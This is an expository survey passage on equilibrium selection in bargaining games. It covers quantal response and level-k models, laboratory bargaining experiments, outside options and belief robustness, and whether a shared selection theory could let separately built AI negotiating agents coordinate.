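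When the players' utilities differ, their most common demands are close to the Nash solution. In one example, player 1's utility from a share x is √(1 + 20x) − 1 and player 2's utility equals its share. The Nash shares are 0.4 and 0.6, and at λ = 20 the most common demands are 0.400 and 0.591. The paper presents this as decisive evidence against the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which it says gives player 1 only 0.126. Under the usual definition, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives player 1 about 0.42, so the example is much weaker evidence for the Nash solution than the paper claims.

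### From random play to one equilibrium

McKelvey and Palfrey also showed how to select an equilibrium by starting from random play at λ = 0 and gradually raising λ. In almost every game, a single path of quantal response equilibria leads from this starting point to one Nash equilibrium, called the limiting logit equilibrium. The method resembles the tracing procedure, except that the players' errors gradually disappear, rather than their reliance on a prior guess.

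In symmetric two-by-two games with two strict equilibria, such as the stag hunt, the path ends at the risk-dominant one. *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games* (Zhang and Hofbauer, 2016) showed that this need not happen when the players' payoffs differ.

The earlier choice between x = 0.6 and x = 0.8 in the unanimity game shows why. Against random play, player 1 does better to name 0.8 and player 2 does better to name 0.6. As λ rises, the player with more at stake, in the utility units we use, stops playing randomly sooner, and the other has to adapt. In the running example, that player is player 2, and the path leads to 0.6, which is also risk-dominant. Dividing all of player 2's utilities by four doesn't change player 2's preferences, but the path then leads to 0.8.

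Unlike risk dominance, the limiting logit equilibrium therefore violates scale invariance. The units in which payoffs are measured do not affect the selection if both players' best replies to random play belong to the same equilibrium. But in a unanimity game with two efficient divisions, each player's best reply to random play is to name their own favourite, so changing the units can always change which division is selected.

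Zhang (2012), in *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection*, proved that in symmetric two-player games, adding one suitable strategy that is always worse than another can make the path end at any symmetric strict equilibrium. Rational players would never use such a strategy, so the result is awkward for a theory of rational choice. It is less awkward for a theory of behaviour, since Zhang points to experiments in which adding such strategies did change what people chose.

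Listing the same option several times also moves the starting point. This became a practical problem when Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) used the method to rank language models in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Ordinary leaderboards average over the prompts that users submit, so a model gains most by improving at whatever many prompts test. Liu and colleagues replaced the average with a three-player game. One player picks a prompt and earns points when two models' answers differ in quality. The other two each pick a model and compete to give the better answer. A model's rating depends on how well it would do at an equilibrium of this game.

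The game can have many equilibria, each giving different ratings, so Liu and colleagues needed a rule for selecting one. If a player has one option A and nine copies of B, starting from random play puts 90% of the weight on B. They changed the starting point so that all the copies share the weight of a single option.

### Thinking a few steps ahead

The level-k model drops the assumption that players predict each other correctly. A level-0 player does not think strategically. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on.

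Suppose that in the running example, level-0 players demand any share from 0 to 1 with equal probability. A demand of d then succeeds with probability 1 − d. A level-1 player 1 maximises d(1 − d) by demanding 1/2. A level-1 player 2 maximises 2√d · (1 − d) by demanding 1/3. If they meet, they leave 1/6 of the money unclaimed.

A level-2 player 1 expects player 2 to demand 1/3, so it demands 2/3. A level-2 player 2 expects player 1 to demand 1/2, so it demands 1/2. These demands add up to 7/6, so both players get nothing. At level 3 the players return to the level-1 demands, and the cycle repeats.

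| | Player 2 at an odd level demands 1/3 | Player 2 at an even level demands 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 at an odd level demands 1/2 | 1/6 is left unclaimed | Even split |
| Player 1 at an even level demands 2/3 | Nash division | No agreement |

Two players at the same level of reasoning never divide the money efficiently, however high that level is. Players do so only when one is at an odd level and the other at an even level. For example, a level-2 player 1 and a level-1 player 2 reach the Nash division.

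The model's predictions depend heavily on how level-0 players behave. If they choose at random among levels of utility instead of shares of money, level-1 players demand 2/3 and 1/3, by the calculation of Anbar and Kalai described earlier. These demands are the Nash solution and are best replies to each other, so players at every higher level make them too. If level-0 players ask for half because it is the obvious number, everyone else also asks for half. Predicting which division people choose therefore requires knowing what they take to be the natural starting point, which the payoffs alone do not determine.

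### What bargainers know about the prizes

*Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) describes a 1975 experiment in which Rudy Nydegger and Guillermo Owen tested Nash's axioms with 30 pairs of students who bargained face to face. Ten pairs divided a dollar, and another ten divided a dollar under a rule that one player could get no more than 60 cents. All twenty pairs split the money equally. The last ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, each worth one cent to one player and two cents to the other. Nash's axiom of scale invariance requires an equal split of the chips, since doubling one player's payoffs should not change the split. All ten pairs instead gave 40 chips to the player for whom they were worth one cent and 20 to the other, so that each earned 40 cents.

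Nydegger and Owen treated money as if it were utility. Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf avoided this assumption in a 1979 experiment, in which players bargained over lottery tickets. A player with 40% of the tickets had a 40% chance of winning a personal prize and otherwise got nothing. If we set the utility of winning the prize at 1 and the utility of getting nothing at 0, a player's utility equals their share of the tickets, regardless of their attitude to risk. The Nash solution is then an equal split of the tickets, whatever the prizes are worth.

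The players negotiated anonymously by computer. In 11 pairs both players knew both prizes, and in 8 pairs each player knew only their own. The table gives player 1's share of the tickets minus player 2's, in percentage points, alongside the predictions of three solutions.

| Prizes (player 1, player 2) | Most player 2 may get | Both prizes known | Own prize known | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Equal expected money |
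|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1, $1 | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $1, $1 | 60% | 1.9 | −1.3 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| $1.25, $3.75 | 100% | 34.6 | −2.5 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| $1.25, $3.75 | 60% | 21.6 | 2.5 | 0 | 25 | 50 |

When players knew only their own prizes, the Nash solution fitted all four games well. When they knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize got many more tickets, and the average split fell between the Nash solution and equal expected money. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution predicted poorly in the second game, where the limit on player 2 made almost no difference.

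Knowing the other player's prize does not change anyone's utility from a given share of the tickets. A theory that uses only the set of possible utilities and the disagreement point must therefore predict the same agreement in both columns, so this result counts against the Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions as well as Nash's.

The good fit in the other column is also open to doubt, because people may have split the tickets equally, as they would split anything else. Roth and Malouf's 1982 experiment supports this suspicion, since they found systematic violations of scale invariance even when players did not know each other's prizes.

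Two follow-up experiments narrowed down the effect. In one, the prizes came in chips, and players could learn how many chips the other stood to win but not what those chips were worth. They could make the same arguments about chips as about money, yet they still split the tickets about equally. The other experiment, reported in *The Role of Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Murnighan, 1982), paired a player who could win $20 with one who could win $5 and varied who knew both prizes. The result depended mostly on whether the $5 player knew both prizes. Agreements clustered around two divisions, equal tickets and equal expected money, and pairs failed to agree more often when they were unsure what the other knew.

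### Expectations that sustain themselves

The clustering suggested that the same game had two natural outcomes, and that players chose between them according to what they expected of each other. Roth and Schoumaker (1982) tested this in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* by giving people different expectations about one game. One player could win $40 and the other $10, and each demanded a share of the lottery tickets. If the demands were incompatible, each player either repeated their own demand or accepted the other's offer, the choice that Zeuthen's theory describes.

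Each person played 25 games. In the first 15, two groups of ten unknowingly played against a computer. It pushed one group towards an equal split of the tickets and the other towards a 20–80 split, which gives both players the same expected money. Members of a third group played only each other. From game 16 on, everyone played members of their own group and could see how each opponent had done in games 11 to 15.

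| Group | $40 player's average share in agreements | $10 player's average share | Failures to agree, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 20–80 | 27.3% | 69.5% | 9 |
| Untrained | 43.2% | 55.7% | 15 |
| Trained on 50–50 | 49.7% | 50.2% | 9 |

The differences lasted through all ten games, with no significant drift. Zeuthen's rule predicts the same result for all three groups, because the player who demands more tickets has the lower risk limit and should concede, whatever happened in earlier games. But a $10 player who has always got 80% of the tickets, and who knows that the opponent has always settled for 20%, has good reason to hold out for 80% again.

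Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993), in *Focal Points and Bargaining*, ran a similar test with Nash's demand game. They conditioned each group to use one of four bargaining solutions and then let the groups play for a long time, by the end of which the median subject behaved as if optimising. This fits equilibrium theory well but doesn't support a unique solution, since every efficient division is an equilibrium of the game. The survey *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* cites both experiments as evidence that an equilibrium can persist once experimenters have induced it.

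### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can coordinate without talking if one option stands out. Such an option, called a focal point, may stand out because of its payoffs, as an equal split does, or because of a label or a precedent. Experimenters usually vary the labels, because few people care about a label for its own sake, whereas someone who chooses an equal split may simply like equality.

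Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich showed in 2008 that labels can stop helping players coordinate when payoffs differ even slightly. Two players each chose X or Y and earned money only if they chose the same letter. When each would earn $5 from either match, about three-quarters chose X, so two players drawn at random would match 64% of the time. When the experimenters added ten cents to one player's payoff from matching on X and to the other's from matching on Y, the matching rate fell to 38%, below the 50% expected from tossing coins.

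Most players in this second version chose the letter that was slightly better for the other player. When the difference was $1 or $5, most chose the letter that was better for themselves, and they matched a little under half the time. Crawford and colleagues explained much of this pattern with a level-k model. The model also predicts that two players at the same level never match in the unanimity game, which has the same structure. A level-1 player assumes that the other player names divisions at random, and so names the division that gives them the most. A level-2 player expects the other player to do this, and so names the other player's favourite.

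Labels did better in an experiment that Andrea Isoni, Anders Poulsen, Robert Sugden and Kei Tsutsui published in 2013. Two players saw discs worth various amounts of money on a table, with one player's base on each side. Each claimed some of the discs without communicating with the other. They kept what they had claimed unless both had claimed the same disc, in which case neither got anything. Players used each disc's distance from the two bases as a cue, which helped them avoid conflict even when it gave one of them less than the other.

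The rules may explain part of the difference between the two experiments. Isoni and colleagues' game resembles the demand game, while Crawford and colleagues' game resembles the unanimity game, in which conceding can also cause a mismatch. The spatial cue, unlike the letter X, also suggests who should have what.

### Which solution fits best?

In 2020, Noemí Navarro and Róbert Veszteg tested the standard axioms in an experiment where people could bargain freely. The agreements supported efficiency, symmetry and the independence of irrelevant alternatives, but not scale invariance. The most common agreement was an equal division, which some pairs chose even when it left one party worse off than disagreement would have. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions fitted the agreements poorly.

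On average, the deal-me-out solution came closest to the agreements. It splits the money equally unless one party has an outside option worth more than half, in which case that party gets the value of the option. The alternating-offers game makes the same prediction when a player can leave after refusing an offer.

People do not always choose an equal split. Fabio Galeotti, Maria Montero and Anders Poulsen found in 2019 that people avoided an equal outcome when another one was better for both. Many pairs also gave up an efficient equal outcome for an unequal one with a larger total. Adding an option could make an existing one more popular by turning it into a compromise, which violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The two experiments therefore give conflicting evidence about that axiom, but neither gives much reason to expect people to reach the Nash solution when they can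 see how much money each will get.

Many of these people probably care about fairness, in which case money doesn't measure their utility. A defender of the Nash solution could use this to explain their agreements. But if we infer the utilities from the agreements, the Nash solution can fit almost any agreement. Roth and Malouf's lottery tickets avoid this problem only if the players care about nothing but their own prizes.

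### Fitting and predicting

Quantal response equilibrium has the same weakness, but more severely. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved that the general model can fit any pattern of behaviour in any normal-form game, even under strong assumptions about the errors. A good fit is therefore not evidence for the model unless researchers restrict it further.

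The logit version is much more restrictive because it has only one free number, λ, but researchers usually estimate λ from the same data the model is supposed to explain. Zhang notes that the estimates tend to rise as players gain experience and can differ greatly between experiments. Predicting play in a new game requires choosing λ in advance. The level-k model requires a similar choice, because its predictions depend on how many people are at each level and on what level-0 players do.

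Manning and Horton illustrate the danger with a made-up example. Suppose people who divide $20 with a passive recipient offer between $6 and $9. The instruction "you randomly offer between $6 and $9" would make an AI agent match these offers, but the instruction would be useless for dividing $5. An instruction to be self-interested but fair might work for both amounts.

Manning and Horton built their own agents using human data from a game in which players ask for an amount between 11 and 20 and earn a bonus for asking for exactly one less than their opponent. They wrote instructions for several depths of strategic reasoning and chose the mixture that best matched the data. They also tested agents based on personality types or historical figures. Some of these matched the original data too, but failed on variants of the game. In four new games, the agents with strategic instructions had prediction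 errors 53–73% smaller than those of agents with no special instructions.

In the test on 1,500 new games described earlier, these agents gave people's actual choices 1.48 times as much probability as a cognitive hierarchy model, a relative of level-k, did. Manning and Horton built the agents months before they created the games and registered the test in advance, so this was a real prediction. But the games were not negotiations over how to divide something, and predicting people's choices well does not explain why they make them.

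The classic selection criteria also fail to predict many choices. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* reports a two-by-two experiment in which only half the subjects chose the strategy that both payoff dominance and risk dominance select.

### Language models as players

Some researchers now use language models as cheap substitutes for human subjects. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, examined how the Qwen 2.5 family of models reasons in two games. In the first, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players average 50, a level-1 player responds to them by picking about 33, and a level-2 player responds to level 1 by picking about 22. People average about 37 because they reason to different depths. Each model mostly picked one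 or two numbers. Up to 14 billion parameters, larger models picked lower numbers, with some exceptions, but the largest model, with 32 billion, picked 44.4 almost every time.

In the second game, four players decided in each of ten rounds how much to contribute to a common pot. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round on average, while the models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size. The largest model contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but it generally did not cut its contribution in the final round, even when told that the round was the last. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a level of reasoning that fits the type of game and keep to it, without revising their beliefs as they play.

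The evidence for fixed levels is suggestive, but the models tested are small and date from 2024. Teo mentions a benchmark in which more capable models stopped cooperating in the last round. Neither game involved bargaining. If a model played the running example's demand game at one fixed level, with random demands at level 0, it could never reach an efficient division with an opponent at the same level.

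In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), Teo also reviewed fifteen comparisons of language models with human subjects. The bargaining studies mostly used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can only accept or refuse, and the dictator game, in which the other has no choice. Models tended to make more equal offers than people did and to refuse fewer unfair offers. In one study, however, models with stronger reasoning came closer to the theoretical solution than to human behaviour.

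Teo calls the direction of these differences strikingly consistent, which seems too strong. In the ultimatum game, the proposer in theory keeps almost everything, so a model cannot be both fairer than people and closer to theory. Many of the studies also used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and few reported differences that Teo could compare. None of the bargaining studies tested a game like Nash's demand game.

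## How the choice of model changes the selected split

A selection theory applies to a game, so someone first has to decide which game describes the negotiation. Two agents can apply the same theory correctly and still make incompatible demands because they modelled the negotiation differently.

Suppose two players divide one unit, each player's utility equals its share, and player 1 could get 0.36 elsewhere. Player 2 gets nothing without an agreement. Earlier sections gave three answers for a case like this:

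- If 0.36 is player 1's disagreement payoff, the Nash solution splits the remaining 0.64 equally, and player 1 gets 0.68.
- If player 1 may leave during alternating offers, it gets 0.50 when the rounds are short.
- Harsanyi and Selten's theory gives it √0.36, or 0.60.

### When the models do not match

The table shows what happens if each player picks one of these models, works out the split, and demands its share in a single round of the demand game.

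| | Player 2 demands 0.32 (Nash) | Player 2 demands 0.40 (Harsanyi and Selten) | Player 2 demands 0.50 (alternating offers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 demands 0.68 (Nash) | Agreement | No agreement | No agreement |
| Player 1 demands 0.60 (Harsanyi and Selten) | 0.08 unclaimed | Agreement | No agreement |
| Player 1 demands 0.50 (alternating offers) | 0.18 unclaimed | 0.10 unclaimed | Agreement |

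Bargaining fails whenever player 1's model favours player 1 more than player 2's model does. If player 1 can still take its option afterwards, a failure costs the pair 0.64 in total, far more than the money left unclaimed in the other mismatches. In the unanimity game, all six mismatches end in failure.

Each player wants both to use the model that favours it, so choosing a model is itself a bargaining game, with a strict equilibrium for each model. The problem remains if each player thinks the other is equally likely to use any of the three models. Player 1's best demand is then 0.60 and player 2's is 0.32, so neither gets the remaining 0.08.

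### One theory, three answers

The three answers come from different theories, but risk dominance alone can produce all of them. Suppose first that player 1 must either take the option before naming a share or lose it. Risk dominance then gives player 1 a share of 0.60 in the unanimity game, as above, and 0.50 in the demand game. The demand game result follows from comparing the splits in which player 1 gets 0.5 and 0.6. A demand of 0.5 succeeds whichever of these splits player 2 has in mind, so player 1 never has a reason to take 0.36 instead, and the option does not affect the comparison. The product of deviation losses is larger at the even split (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05) than at the other (0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04).

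Now suppose player 1 can still take the option after bargaining fails. Player 1 then loses only its share minus 0.36 from a failure, and risk dominance selects 0.68 in both games. Two agents who both trust risk dominance therefore also have to agree on whether the option remains available after a failure and, if it does not, on whether demands must match exactly.

### The outside-option principle

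Player 1 would never leave alternating offers for an outside option worth 0.36, because staying is worth almost 0.5. According to the outside-option principle, an option changes the agreement only if it is worth more than the player would get by staying, and the player then gets exactly the option's value. If the option were worth 0.6, player 1 would get 0.6.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the principle in an experiment and found that it predicted well in comparison with the conventional use of the Nash solution. This result supports the principle for bargainers who can leave in this way, but it does not settle what to do when the option works differently.

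The selected split depends, for example, on when a player can leave. In the standard model, a player can leave only after refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to improve its terms. Avner Shaked considered deals made over the telephone, where a player can also hang up as soon as the other side refuses. For patient players, an outside option worth 0.36 still has no effect, but one worth more than half can produce several equilibria, which differ in whether the other side believes a threat that the offer is final.

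The source of the 0.36 also matters. *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, by Abreu and Manea, studies a seller who can trade with either of two buyers. If one buyer values the object at 1 and the other at 0.36, the principle predicts a price of 0.5 when everyone is patient. But the seller's alternative is now another negotiation, whose result depends on what everyone expects. Abreu and Manea find that subgame-perfect equilibria allow any price from 0.5 to 1, and that some involve costly delay or a sale to the wrong buyer. Restoring the principle's prediction requires a further refinement.

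### Details of the model

An agreement that nobody would choose can still affect the selected split. If player 1's disagreement payoff is 0.36, a rule that prevents player 1 from getting more than 0.8 lowers its Kalai-Smorodinsky share from 0.68 to about 0.62, while its Nash share stays at 0.68. If both players use the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution but only player 2 includes the rule in its model, they demand 0.68 and 0.38, which add up to more than 1, so bargaining fails.

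Rounding can also change the selected split. An agent that considers only tenths finds the largest Nash product at 0.7, while one that considers hundredths finds it at 0.68. If player 1 uses tenths and player 2 uses hundredths, they demand 0.7 and 0.32, which add up to 1.02. Van Damme, Selten and Winter showed that in alternating-offers bargaining, a coarse money unit combined with very short rounds can make every division an equilibrium outcome.

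The order of moves matters most when there are few rounds. Player 1 gets everything if it makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, but 0.36 if player 2 makes the offer. With alternating offers and a discount factor of 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.526, so two agents who each assume they go first demand a total of 1.053. The first proposer's advantage disappears as the rounds become shorter.

The selected split also depends on how money is converted into utility. If player 2's utility is the square root of its share, the Nash solution with a disagreement payoff of 0.36 for player 1 gives player 1 0.787, compared with 0.68 if both players are risk-neutral. Player 1 may believe that player 2 is this risk-averse while player 2 calculates as if both were risk-neutral. Their demands then total 1.107, which is more than the 1 available.

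Listing a strategy twice or assuming a different type of mistake can also change the selected equilibrium, as earlier sections showed. Sometimes even a model's builders cannot explain why its answer changes. Van Damme describes how Harsanyi and Selten's theory applies to the sale of a work of art that may be a forgery, when only the seller knows whether it is genuine. Depending on the game's parameters, the theory selects no trade, a price equal to the buyer's expected value, or a compromise. The price jumps at certain parameter values, and Güth and Selten admitted that they had no plausible intuitive explanation for this.

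### Beliefs about beliefs

Even if two agents agree on every detail of the game, selection can depend on what each believes about the other's beliefs. Weinstein and Yildiz proved a general result about this in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (2007). It concerns iterated reasoning, the repeated deletion of actions that are never a best reply, which rules out no demand in the demand game. For any action that survives this process, some arbitrarily small change in the players' beliefs makes it the only survivor. The change is small in that it barely alters what each player believes about the payoffs, about the other's beliefs, and so on up to any chosen level. Beliefs beyond that level may change a lot.

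In the demand game, a player's only rational demand can depend on a mistake about payoffs that neither player has made. Imagine a player 2 who mistakenly thinks it will be paid only if it demands 0.4. A player 1 who knows the true payoffs but is sure it faces this player 2 must demand 0.6. A player 2 who knows the true payoffs but is sure it faces this player 1 must demand 0.4. After twenty such steps, we reach a player who knows the payoffs, is sure that the other knows them, is sure that the other is sure of this, and so on for many levels. This player's only rational demand still depends on the mistake of the first imagined player 2. If that player 2 had thought that only a demand of 0.32 would pay, player 1 would have to demand 0.68.

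The two players' beliefs can come from different chains, so that player 1's only rational demand is 0.68 and player 2's is 0.5. Each player is then sure of something false about the other, although many levels of their beliefs look ordinary.

Harsanyi and Selten aimed to find one solution for every game. Under Weinstein and Yildiz's assumptions, iterated reasoning alone leaves a single action in nearly every situation, so no selection theory is needed. Beliefs that leave several surviving actions are exceptional, because a tiny change to them is enough to leave just one. But someone who knows only finitely many levels of the players' beliefs, with a little error, cannot tell which action is left. A prediction is safe against these small changes only if it holds for every action that survived in the original game. Predictions based on payoff dominance or risk dominance are therefore not safe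 when they rule out a surviving action.

*Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2012) extended the argument to alternating offers with a finite list of divisions. For any division and any round, some beliefs close to those in the ordinary game make agreement on that division in that round the only rational outcome, and both players are almost certain of it in advance. For example, player 1 could get nine-tenths in round ten. Subgame perfection rules out such outcomes in the ordinary game because they rest on empty threats, but it cannot rule them out under the changed beliefs, which leave no alternative.

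### Are all small changes equally plausible?

In Weinstein and Yildiz's version of Rubinstein's 1989 e-mail game, two players choose whether to attack. Each gets 0.4 if both attack, a player who attacks alone gets −0.6, and a player who holds back gets 0. Attacking is worthwhile only if the other player is at least 60% likely to attack, so holding back is risk-dominant.

Now suppose there was initially an even chance that the payoffs were different and made attacking always a mistake. Player 1 learns the payoffs, and if they are the normal ones, the players' computers exchange confirmations until one is lost. Each message has a one-half chance of being lost. A player who gets no reply believes there is a two-thirds chance that its last message was lost. Player 2 holds back if it hears nothing, so player 1 holds back if its first message gets no reply, and so on. Neither player attacks, however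 many messages get through. But if the different payoffs had instead made attacking always right, both players would attack, by the same reasoning.

Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris use a stricter test of closeness, under which the normal payoffs must have been very likely from the start. The strange case is then rare, and its influence has to spread step by step to much more common cases. Attacking requires a player to be over 60% sure that the other is already committed to attacking, so each step must cover fewer cases than the last, and the spread soon stops. Holding back requires a player to be only 40% sure that the other is committed to holding back, so the steps can grow until they cover almost all cases. Under this test, a nearby game can force both players to hold back, but none can force both to attack, which favours risk dominance.

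Weinstein and Yildiz reply that many situations have no initial stage with agreed probabilities. The players arrive with beliefs, as two strangers would. Penta (2013) objects to a different assumption, that for every action there are payoffs the players cannot completely rule out that would make it the best choice whatever the other player does. Penta considers this unnecessarily demanding in many settings. If both players in the demand game could rule out anyone being paid only for a demand of 0.4, the chain described above could not start.

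These replies limit the theorem's practical importance, and Weinstein and Yildiz concede that the beliefs they construct for alternating offers are complicated and hard to interpret. But a negotiator who has promised never to accept less than 0.4 is plausible and could start a similar chain. Anyone who defends a particular split must therefore specify both the payoffs and the beliefs the players may hold.

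### Optimism and different priors

Players can also disagree openly about the future. Suppose they can split a value of 1 today or wait until tomorrow, when the value will have shrunk by 10% and one of them will make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer. Player 1 would take everything that remains if it made that offer, and would get 36% of it if player 2 made the offer. If both think the chances are even, waiting is worth 0.612 to player 1 and 0.288 to player 2. These amounts add up to 0.9, so the players can settle today. If each thinks it has a 60% chance of making the offer, the amounts rise to 0.670 and 0.346, which add up to more than 1, so no settlement today satisfies both.

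Yildiz found that this familiar explanation of delay depends on there being only two periods. If there is no deadline, a new draw each day decides who proposes, and each player always thinks it has a 60% chance, then waiting is worth only about 0.46 to each, so they agree at once. Waiting is worth so little because whoever proposes tomorrow will have to leave the other enough to stop it from waiting, and the other's optimism raises that amount. Player 1's option makes no difference here, because 0.36 is less than the value of waiting.

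Optimism can still cause delay under other conditions. Yildiz (2011), in *Bargaining with Optimism*, reports that optimistic players facing a nearby deadline wait until the last period before it. They also wait if they expect events to prove them right and persuade the other side. Such delays can be very costly, even when both players know from the start that they will happen.

Different beliefs can prevent agreement altogether when players commit themselves at the same time. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give an example in which two people delegate the choice of a meeting time to programs that can read each other's code. Each person gets 3 from their favourite slot and 1 from either the other's favourite or a third slot, but nothing if the programs choose differently. If each expects the other's program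 to give way only to a program that never budges, it is rational for each to submit a program that never budges, and they do not meet.

In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges calls the underlying difficulty the prior selection problem. Many priors are reasonable, and no rule of individual rationality picks out just one. One side may consider its threat credible while the other takes it for a bluff.

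### Options that one side has not thought of

An option that a player is unaware of is missing from the player's model, which is different from being judged unlikely. *Partial Awareness* (2018) studies how this affects contracts by treating a contract as a set of sentences in the parties' own language. The parties cannot make terms depend on something they cannot express, so the contract can be inefficient.

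In the worked case, suppose both players use the Nash solution with the option as the disagreement payoff, but player 2 has never considered that player 1 might have an option. Player 2 sees a symmetric problem and demands 0.5, while player 1 demands 0.68, so bargaining fails. Player 1 could mention the option first, but player 2 would have to believe that it exists and is worth 0.36. If both use the alternating-offers model instead, player 2's ignorance does not change the outcome, because an option worth less than half does not affect the split.

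## Whether a selection theory could coordinate separately built AI agents

Suppose two companies build negotiating agents without consulting each other, and the agents later have to divide a gain. If both agents could work out the same division from the structure of the game, they would need neither a shared history nor an agreement between the companies. The hope that a selection theory could do this rests on five premises:

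1. The theory selects one outcome in each game the agents face.
2. All the agents use that theory.
3. They apply it to the same model of the situation.
4. Each agent expects the others to do so.
5. No developer gains by building an agent that uses another theory.

If all five premises are true, each agent demands its share of the selected agreement, and that demand is a best reply to what the others do. Making the agents more intelligent would not by itself make the premises true. Torges, who builds on a 2019 research agenda by Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev might have failed to reach a deal. Torges distinguishes two difficulties. The agents may aim for different equilibria, each of them sound, or they may start with different beliefs about each other's private information,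 which is the prior selection problem.

### One outcome

For two players who know each other's utilities, risk dominance selects the Nash solution in both the unanimity game and the demand game, unless several agreements tie. But when players have private information, Myerson's axioms can leave several solutions, and in some large games nobody has a practical way to compute the equilibrium that Harsanyi and Selten's theory selects.

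A theory that selects only payoffs also leaves the agents' actions undetermined. In a March 2021 draft, *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues study an uneven battle of the sexes in which two players repeatedly choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, neither gets anything.

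The Nash product is largest when the players get average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which they can achieve by alternating between the concerts. But if one agent starts with Bach, the other starts with Stravinsky and neither adjusts, they go to different concerts every time, although both are following the Nash solution. This problem is fairly mild because the players care little about the order, so almost any convention would solve it.

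### One theory

Agreeing on a theory is harder, because the players prefer different ones. In the concert game, maximising the sum of the utilities selects Bach every time, which is best for player 1. The egalitarian solution selects Stravinsky every time, which is best for player 2. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both select an even mixture of the two concerts. Textbooks contain arguments for all four theories.

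Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when agents learn the game separately. One of their methods was LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), in which each agent accounts for how its own changes will affect what the other learns. Over 40 training runs, agents from the same run averaged payoffs of 2.69 and 1.34, close to the best they could do together. But in some runs the agents had learned to always choose Bach, in others to always choose Stravinsky, and in others to alternate, even though they all used the same algorithm and nobody had told them to prefer different solutions. When the experimenters paired agents from different runs, a test called cross-play, the averages fell by about half, to 1.30 and 0.70.

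In their other method, the experimenters gave each agent an explicit goal for the pair. The agent learned to play for that goal and punished an opponent that it caught defecting. Some agents aimed for the largest total payoff, and others for the largest total after a penalty for inequality.

| Goals of the two agents | Training | Player 1's average | Player 2's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both largest total | Together | 3.97 | 1.01 |
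| Both largest total | Separate | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both averse to inequality | Together | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Both averse to inequality | Separate | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One of each | Separate | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Separate training did almost no harm when the agents shared a goal. When their goals differed, they never once met at a concert.

Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, extended the comparison to four games. Separately trained agents typically cooperated in the two games that have one obvious cooperative outcome, one of which was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The other two were the concert game and a coin game, in which agents collect coins on a grid and one player benefits more than the other from full cooperation. In these, agents did slightly worse in cross-play when they had the same goal and far worse when they had different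 ones. Some agents in the coin game also mistook the other's attempt to play fairly for cheating and punished it.

The agents were small, played simple games, and knew each other's rewards. The experimenters chose the conflicting goals. The results therefore show how badly a disagreement about theories can turn out, but not how often real developers would disagree.

Torges describes several ways in which separately built agents might end up with compatible approaches to bargaining. Advanced agents might reason together about which axioms a fair solution should satisfy. One supplier might build a bargaining module so good that every developer uses it. Or developers might release early systems that interact badly and adjust them until they work together. Leaving the choice to the agents is difficult because each theory favours someone, so choosing one is another bargaining problem that needs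 its own theory, and so on without end. Training may also have fixed an agent's idea of an acceptable deal before any such discussion starts.

### One model, including beliefs

Two agents that use the same theory can still make incompatible demands if they model the situation differently, as in the earlier case of an outside option worth 0.36. The prior selection problem is one version of this, and it remains even when the agents agree on the rules and possible payoffs.

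Suppose agent A threatens to destroy something worth 100 to agent B unless B hands over 30. Some agents can bind themselves to carry out their threats, while others only bluff. B should pay if it thinks the chance that A is bound is above 30%. A is bound and assumes B puts the chance at 50%, so it expects B to pay. But B puts it at 20% and refuses. A then carries out the threat, which harms both.

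If both had started from 20%, A would have known that the threat would fail and would not have made it. If both had started from 50%, B would have paid. Both figures could be reasonable, because there may be little evidence about how often agents of this kind are bound. Torges notes that in machine learning, such beliefs could come from the random numbers that initialise a network, or from the opponents it met in training.

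The agents cannot easily fix this by telling each other their estimates, because B gains by claiming to think that A is bluffing. Developers could instead agree, before a dispute arises, on a method for deriving the estimates from public evidence. They would not have to agree on anything else about their agents' design.

### Expecting the same of others

An agent that uses the right theory and the right model still needs a reason to expect that its opponent does too. Software may have an advantage over people in this, because one program can sometimes read another's code. DiGiovanni and colleagues recall a program that the economist Preston McAfee described in 1984 for the prisoner's dilemma. It cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither gains by submitting a different one. A bargaining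 program could likewise insist on the Nash solution only when it meets a copy of itself.

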